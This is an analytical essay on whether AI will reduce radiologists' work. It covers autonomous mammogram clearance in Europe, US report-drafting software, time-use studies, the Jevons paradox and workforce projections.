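On 2 September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced a European certificate for software that reports clearly normal screening mammograms without a radiologist reading them. At least one radiologist must read each of the remaining mammograms. The certificate covers only organised screening programmes, so the software cannot report a mammogram alone when a woman has found a lump (Constantin 2026, *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*).

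Vara (2026) attributes the certificate to a monitoring system as much as to the model. The system tracks changes in equipment and daily performance at each site, and sends all mammograms back to radiologists if the figures move outside set limits. This could detect when a model starts to fail after a clinic replaces its scanner. It would be slower to detect a rise in missed cancers, since some are discovered only months or years later.

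Constantin's main criticism is that Vara's headline study tested the software as an aid to radiologists rather than having it report in their place. The study, PRAIM, covered 461,818 women in Germany. *PRAIM Studie* describes how the software labelled some mammograms "normal" in the radiologists' worklist and warned them if they were about to clear one that it had rated highly suspicious. Researchers can roughly estimate what the software would miss alone by counting the cancers that radiologists found among mammograms labelled normal. That count leaves out cancers that the radiologists also missed, perhaps because the label reassured them.

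Vara's certificate is a first for breast screening, but *AI Enters the Radiology Department* reported that ChestLink, which identifies normal chest X-rays, had already received European approval as an autonomous system. In 2022 its maker, Oxipit, told The Verge that it planned to apply to the FDA too. The Verge noted that European certificates were quicker and easier to obtain than FDA clearance.

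A certificate also does not oblige anyone to use the software. Vara says adoption will depend on each country's guidelines, and its chief executive, Jonas Muff, wrote in a company post that screening programmes would not adopt autonomous reading "tomorrow".

### American software that drafts reports

In the United States, companies are getting closer to automating the whole read while still having a radiologist sign the report. In June 2026 Aidoc announced that the FDA had granted a breakthrough designation to First Read, which drafts the text of chest X-ray reports, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). Harrison.ai announced a breakthrough designation in November for software that drafts a report from the current image, earlier scans and the patient's history, which most image-reading models have lacked.

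A breakthrough designation gives a company more contact with the FDA during development and priority review when it applies for authorisation, but does not permit it to sell the product. Harrison.ai's announcement, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), describes the software as investigational and says that only 16 percent of breakthrough devices have received marketing authorisation. The share will probably rise, because companies are still developing some of the others. Harrison.ai has obtained clearance for two of its four breakthrough devices.

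In a pilot study, showing radiologists the draft cut their reporting time by 49 percent. If savings that large held up in practice, a hospital could need far fewer radiologist hours per scan, and might employ fewer radiologists, even if the rule still required a radiologist to approve each report.

### The dispute over Mitchell Katz

Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's 11 public hospitals, thinks regulation is the main thing stopping AI from replacing many radiologists. "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment," he told a panel on 25 March 2026, "if we are ready to do the regulatory challenge." He proposed that AI read mammograms first and radiologists check only the abnormal ones. He said this could bring major savings and give more women access to screening. He asked the other hospital chiefs why they shouldn't push New York State to change its rules. Sandra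 Scott, who runs a small Brooklyn hospital with tight finances, said it would be "a game-changer", according to Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace*.

Radiologists responded angrily. Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, told Radiology Business that AI-only reads "would immediately result in patient harm and death". Seth, who works for the reporting-software company Rad AI, argued that radiologists interpret a scan in light of the patient's history, and that without them it would be unclear whether the hospital, the doctor or the vendor was responsible for a mistake. He noted that vendors explicitly disclaim responsibility for diagnoses.

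Jack Brunner, who directs radiology for Los Angeles County's public health system, disputed the savings. He said radiology labour makes up less than 1 percent of the system's $9.2 billion budget, AuntMinnie's *ARRS* reported. Cutting that labour could still save up to about $92 million a year, but it would not close the $1.2 billion deficit the system expects within four years.

David Lubarsky, who runs the Westchester Medical Center network and was on the panel with Katz, made the narrower claim that when AI clears a woman who is not at high risk, it is wrong only about 3 times in 10,000. He later complained that headlines had wrongly presented hospital chiefs as wanting to replace radiologists. According to DistilINFO, he said his point was that AI correctly reads "an essentially negative scan" in low-risk patients 99.97 percent of the time. Rad AI's *Radiologists Aren't Being Replaced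 by AI* calls this an argument for triage, not replacement. But if no radiologist reads the scans that AI clears, triage does replace radiologists for those scans.

Lubarsky's first statement is about how many cleared women have cancer, while the second, taken literally, is about how many healthy women the software clears. The first matters more for safety, but it sounds more impressive than it is. In ordinary screening about 50 women in 10,000 have cancer, so a program that cleared everyone would be right 99.5 percent of the time. An error rate of 3 in 10,000 would still be very good if Westchester counted cancers that appeared later, but the true rate could be much higher if it counted only those that a radiologist spotted on the same mammogram.

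Katz's plan is not as absurd as Suhail suggests, because it closely resembles what Vara may now do in Europe. But Katz went further than the evidence when he said that hospitals could do it "at this moment". At least one radiologist read every mammogram in the Swedish MASAI trial, and PRAIM tested software that assisted radiologists, so neither study directly shows what happens when no radiologist reads the mammogram.

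### Would better software be enough?

The FDA makes most of its demands because software loses accuracy in hospitals. Software that stayed accurate on new scanners and reliably rejected scans it could not interpret would meet many of those demands. Muff writes that the algorithms' performance had little to do with the delay in approving autonomous mammography, but the first obstacle he lists is that performance can shift with new equipment, different clinics and a changing population. Mousa gives the same problem as her first explanation.

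Other rules would still apply however good the software became. Medical Protection makes no exception for accurate systems. The British company behold.ai said it had clearance in 2020 for software that identifies normal chest X-rays, but according to The Verge, UK regulators still required a radiologist to check every decision in 2022. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, although Vara's certificate suggests that people can meet this requirement by supervising the system without reading each scan.

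These rules also make it harder to find out whether they are still needed. The best evidence would come from trials in which software clears some scans alone, but a hospital needs permission and insurance to run one. Muff expects Vara's certificate to make such studies easier in Europe.

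## Would AI that reads scans well leave radiologists with less work?

Mousa argues in Works in Progress that even if software read scans accurately in every hospital and regulators let it work alone, radiologists might end up busier, because reading scans is only part of their job and doctors may order more of them.

### How much of the day goes on reading

Mousa's figure of 36 percent comes from Vancouver. For Dhanoa, Dhesi and colleagues (2013), in *The Evolving Role of the Radiologist*, a trained observer followed 14 staff radiologists at one academic and two community hospitals and recorded what they did. The observer watched for about 154 hours over 20 working days in the autumn of 2012, according to Yee (2013), in *Radiologists spend only a third of their time reading images*. The radiologists spent their time as follows:

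- 36.4 percent interpreting images
- 12.7 percent on protocols, which set out how technologists should carry out each requested scan
- 7.1 percent on personal time
- 43.8 percent on everything else, including supervising scans, image-guided procedures, teaching, meetings, consulting other doctors and caring for patients

They also dealt with other staff six times an hour on average, and over 81 percent of these exchanges directly affected a patient's care at that moment.

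A commenter on the Works in Progress essay objected to the total because it includes meals and personal time. It also includes teaching and interventional work, which many radiologists don't do and nobody expects current AI to take over. The commenter concluded that a typical radiologist probably spends most of the working day on images.

The objection is partly right. The researchers left out interventional radiologists, as Ko (2013) notes in *Radiologists spend only 36.4% of their time reading images, study*. But the diagnostic radiologists still spent 10.9 percent of their time on image-guided procedures, according to Health Imaging's *Noninterpretative duties gobble more than half of the work day*. Excluding those procedures and personal time, reading takes up 44 percent of the remaining time. A radiologist who only read scans, set protocols and talked to colleagues (17.8 percent of the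 time, by the reader's count) would spend a narrow majority of the day, about 54 percent, reading.

Other studies suggest that radiologists spend about half their time interpreting scans. Thirteen pediatric radiologists at Nationwide Children's Hospital spent 52 percent of their time this way, according to Health Imaging's *Interruptions in medical imaging*. In *Quantification of Non-Relative Value Unit (“non-RVU”) Generating Activities Performed by Academic Radiologists*, Long and Sereni report that the 16 radiologists they observed at the University of Massachusetts in 2023 spent 54 percent of their time on work that earns payment and lost 11 percent to computer problems.

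Mousa's 36 percent is probably too low for American radiologists as a whole. The radiologists studied all worked in hospitals where colleagues could walk in with questions, and someone reading scans from home probably spends much more of the day reading. In *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce*, the Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz (2025) averaged the Vancouver results with those for a single neuroradiology trainee and estimated that performing and interpreting scans takes up 66.7 percent of the job. He thought even this estimate was weighted towards academic hospitals, so he also tested 80 percent.

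Mousa also gives talking to patients as an example of what fills the rest of a radiologist's day. In Langlotz's average, it takes 0.2 percent of the time. *The identity and role of the radiologist in 2020*, a European survey, found that 76 percent of respondents regularly met patients face to face, mostly during ultrasound scans. The two figures are compatible, since the conversations may be short.

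AI could also reduce the work radiologists do besides reading scans. Langlotz cites research in which AI could choose the protocol for 69 percent of scans with 95 percent accuracy, and he assumes such tools will cut the time spent on protocols by 60 percent.

### How many more scans would it take?

Mousa's argument about demand relies on the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently leads people to use more of it in total. The economist William Stanley Jevons described it in 1865, arguing that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's coal consumption. In radiology, the paradox would hold only if faster reading led to enough extra scans to take up all the time saved.

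Suppose radiologists work 100 hours, 36 of them reading scans, and AI halves the reading time. The same scans now take 82 hours, so the number of scans must rise by 22 percent to fill 100 hours again. If they instead spend 70 of the 100 hours reading, the same scans take 65 hours and the number must rise by 54 percent.

This assumes that the rest of the work grows in proportion to the number of scans. Protocol work does, and consultations probably do, but teaching and staff meetings mostly don't. If none of the other work grew, the number of scans would have to double for reading alone to fill the freed hours.

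| Share of time spent reading | Fall in hours if scans stay constant | Extra scans needed if other work grows with scans | Extra scans needed if other work stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 18% | 22% | 100% |
| 50% | 25% | 33% | 100% |
| 70% | 35% | 54% | 100% |

Whether AI itself brings in those scans depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in volume for each 1 percent fall in price. An elasticity above 1 would increase radiologists' hours if their time were the whole price of a scan, but the price also covers the scanner, the technologist and the building. If the radiologist's time makes up a fifth of the price, cutting the time per scan by 1 percent lowers the price by only 0.2 percent. For radiologists' hours to rise, that small price cut has to increase the number of scans by more than about 1 percent, which requires an elasticity above 5. In general, the elasticity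 has to exceed 1 divided by the radiologist's share of the price.

That condition is hard to meet, and the price may not fall at all. Insurers usually pay a set fee for a scan, however quickly the radiologist reads it, and insured patients pay only part of the fee. Waiting time may therefore matter more than price. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reported that the time American Medicare patients waited for a report rose by 33.4 percent in 2024, though by only 11.6 percent for CT and 4.5 percent for MRI. Faster reading would first clear the backlog of unread scans. It would do less for patients waiting to be scanned, especially where technologists are scarce.

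Radiologists can stay busy without any Jevons effect if the number of scans is growing for other reasons. This possibility affects how to interpret Mousa's main historical precedent.

### From film to digital images

In the early 2000s, American hospitals replaced film with picture archiving and communication systems (PACS), which store scans and display them on any connected screen. Mousa cites a study at Vancouver General Hospital in which radiologists' productivity rose by 27 percent for plain X-rays and 98 percent for CT within a year. Reporting times fell by half or more. Yet she writes that hospitals laid off no radiologists, and that scans per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60 percent from 2000 to 2008. She infers that faster service created new demand. Whole-body CT, for example, was once reserved for exceptional trauma cases and is now common.

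Her evidence comes from different places and years, with productivity figures from Canada and growth in scans from the United States. The reporting times come from *The impact of a health IT changeover on Medical Imaging Department work* (Georgiou, Prgomet and colleagues, 2015), a study of X-rays ordered in one emergency department. The median wait for a report fell from 76 to 38 hours for patients sent home and from 84 to 35 hours for those admitted. But the department introduced its new IT system between the spring of 2010 and the spring of 2011, after the American growth that Mousa wants to explain.

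The Vancouver gains were also unusually large. Singh, Aviv and colleagues write in *Increased Cross-sectional Imaging Workload* that most estimates put the gain from PACS at 10 to 20 percent. They found that the number of images in each CT study had since risen by 710 percent, which cancelled out even the largest estimated gains. Better scanners thus created work in a different way, by giving radiologists more to look at in every scan.

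A radiologist who otherwise praised the essay replied that CT and MRI use had been rising long before hospitals went digital. The available figures fit this. According to AuntMinnie's *Rad workload shows double-digit increase*, the average American radiologist handled about 11,100 procedures in 1992, 12,800 in 1998–99 and 13,900 in 2003. According to KFF Health News' *Medical Imaging Tests Are Overused, Drive Up U.S. Health Care Costs*, imaging tests at one Washington State health plan rose from 260 per 1,000 patients in 1997 to 478 in 2006.

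What happened after 2008 is harder to reconcile with Mousa's explanation. Imaging stayed digital, but Americans had fewer scans. AuntMinnie's *New study confirms stabilization of imaging use* gives these rates per 1,000 patients:

| Patients | 2003 | Peak | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare | 3,873 | 4,422 (2008) | 3,410 |
| Commercially insured, aged 45 to 64 | 1,586 | 2,175 (2008) | 1,976 |
| Commercially insured, aged 18 to 44 | 868 | 1,188 (2009) | 982 |

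The fall happened when Medicare began bundling separate billing codes in its payments for several kinds of scan. Part of the fall may therefore reflect a change in how scans were counted. But if the fall was real, payment rules can outweigh the effect of faster technology.

*Implementation of computerised physician order entry (CPOE)* provides the most direct test, comparing a hospital trust in England that installed PACS with three control trusts. The share of inpatients who had a CT scan rose from 8.1 to 10.2 percent at the trust with PACS, but rose more at the controls. One trust is a small sample, and doctors may take years to change their habits. Still, if digital images were a major cause of the growth in scanning, the share should not have risen less at the trust that installed PACS.

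Scanning may also have increased for other reasons. Ageing raises the total, because Medicare patients had more than four times as many scans each as adults under 45 in 2003. But it cannot explain most of the rise in scans per patient, since the rate for both commercially insured age groups rose by 37 percent between 2003 and its peak. Some doctors also profit from scanners they own, a practice known as self-referral. AuntMinnie reported on a study of this practice among insured Californians during a period when MRI use rose by 51 percent in four years.

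Fear of lawsuits may also lead doctors to order scans that patients don't need. The study of the Washington health plan found that the numbers of abdomen, spine, chest and nervous system scans grew at almost identical rates. Rebecca Smith-Bindman, one of the researchers, told Diagnostic Imaging that this suggested some of the increase was not directly related to symptoms. Defensive ordering could produce that pattern, but so could financial incentives or having more scanners.

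Film's disappearance is good evidence that radiologists can become more productive without losing their jobs, but weak evidence that productivity created the extra demand. AuntMinnie's *PACS boosts productivity, reporting times* describes a London hospital that installed a digital imaging system (PACS) in 2003. Between 2002 and 2006, its monthly examinations rose by 30 percent and its number of radiologists by 15 percent. Longwoods' *Up to $1 billion in annual radiology cost savings and efficiencies uncovered* (2009) reports on a study for Canada Health Infoway, which invests in digital health systems. The study estimated that digital imaging had raised productivity by the equivalent of more than 500 extra radiologists at a time when Canada was short of them. In both cases, the technology helped radiologists, who were in short supply, keep up with growing demand.

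### What AI does to radiologists' time now

Surveys of AI use are weak evidence of hours saved. Mousa's figure of 48 percent includes every radiologist who uses AI at all, perhaps on only a few scans a week. She quotes it in a passage about American hospitals but doesn't say which country the radiologists worked in. The 19 percent who reported a high degree of success may have meant better accuracy rather than faster work.

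Langlotz reviewed the published measurements of AI's effect on radiologists' productivity in December 2025 and found surprisingly few. Software that drafts X-ray reports had raised productivity by 15 percent. He found weak evidence that software for detecting abnormalities saves time on chest X-rays, and none for other scans. There was no published data on whether summaries of a patient's history save time.

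Triage software, which moves urgent cases to the top of the list, saves radiologists almost no work because they still have to read every scan. A developer of mammography software made the same point in reply to Mousa, and added that triage could do harm if radiologists then hurry through the harder cases further down the list.

Some tools add work by looking for problems that the doctor did not ask about, such as calcium in the heart's arteries on a chest CT. The radiologist has to check and report each result, which Langlotz assumes adds 2 percent to reading time for CT and X-rays. The older mammography software also slowed reading. In *Interpretation time for screening mammography*, each extra mark on the images added about 4 percent to the reading time, or roughly five seconds on a two-minute read.

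Langlotz's assumption that drafting will save 20 percent of reading time could be too cautious if results from the newest systems hold up in routine work. Radiologists using RADAR read abdominal CT scans almost a third faster, and Harrison.ai's draft reports nearly halved reporting time in a pilot.

His model combines estimates of how 12 kinds of AI tool will affect radiologists' work, many of them based on his own judgement. It projects that radiologists' hours will fall by 33 percent in five years, with a range of 14 to 49 percent. Most of the reduction comes from drafting reports and from delegation, in which software clears normal scans without a radiologist reading them. He assumes that delegation will remove half of mammogram reading and 40 percent of X-ray reading, but American hospitals currently lack the regulatory approval for it.

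When Langlotz raises the share of time radiologists spend reading scans to 80 percent, his projection changes only slightly, to 35 percent. His forecast therefore depends less on the dispute over the Vancouver study than on how much AI speeds up reading and how many scans it can handle alone.

Langlotz still thinks job losses are unlikely, because growth in the number of scans will probably "more than offset" the savings. His central estimate is a 33 percent cut in hours, which would take 49 percent more scans to offset. He notes that the number of CT, MRI and similar scans nearly doubled over the past decade, or grew about 41 percent every five years. At that rate, growth would not quite offset the cut, and total hours would fall by about 5 percent. Offsetting his low estimate would take only 16 percent more scans, while offsetting his high estimate would take nearly twice as many scans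 as now. He regards the projections as an upper limit, since few hospitals will adopt every tool, so the outcome depends heavily on how fast hospitals buy and use them.

### Which other jobs are like radiology?

Mousa extends the argument to any job with varied tasks, high stakes and elastic demand, where she expects software to create more human work at first. She contrasts these jobs with content moderation, where machines make 94 percent of decisions at Facebook and 98 percent at Instagram. She thinks many of the more sophisticated knowledge jobs are more like radiology.

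Varied tasks and high stakes can slow the loss of work, but only growing demand can increase the amount of work. Of these three conditions, growing demand has the weakest support in radiology's history. Someone applying the argument to law or accounting would need evidence that clients will buy much more of the service when it gets cheaper, or that demand is already growing fast.

Content moderation differs from radiology as Mousa's argument requires, because a wrong decision about one post usually does little harm and the platform can reverse it. But her percentages are shares of decisions, not of jobs. If most of the posts that machines handle would otherwise have gone unreviewed, a platform could automate 98 percent of its decisions and still employ as many moderators as before.

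One of her readers proposed a different test: whether workers have other profitable work to do once software takes over the routine part. The reader thought bank tellers did not. Radiologists do have other useful work, but hospitals may not earn much from it. At the University of Massachusetts, radiologists spent 19 percent of their time on patient care that brought in no payment, and Long and Sereni proposed, among other improvements, having coordinators take on some of it.
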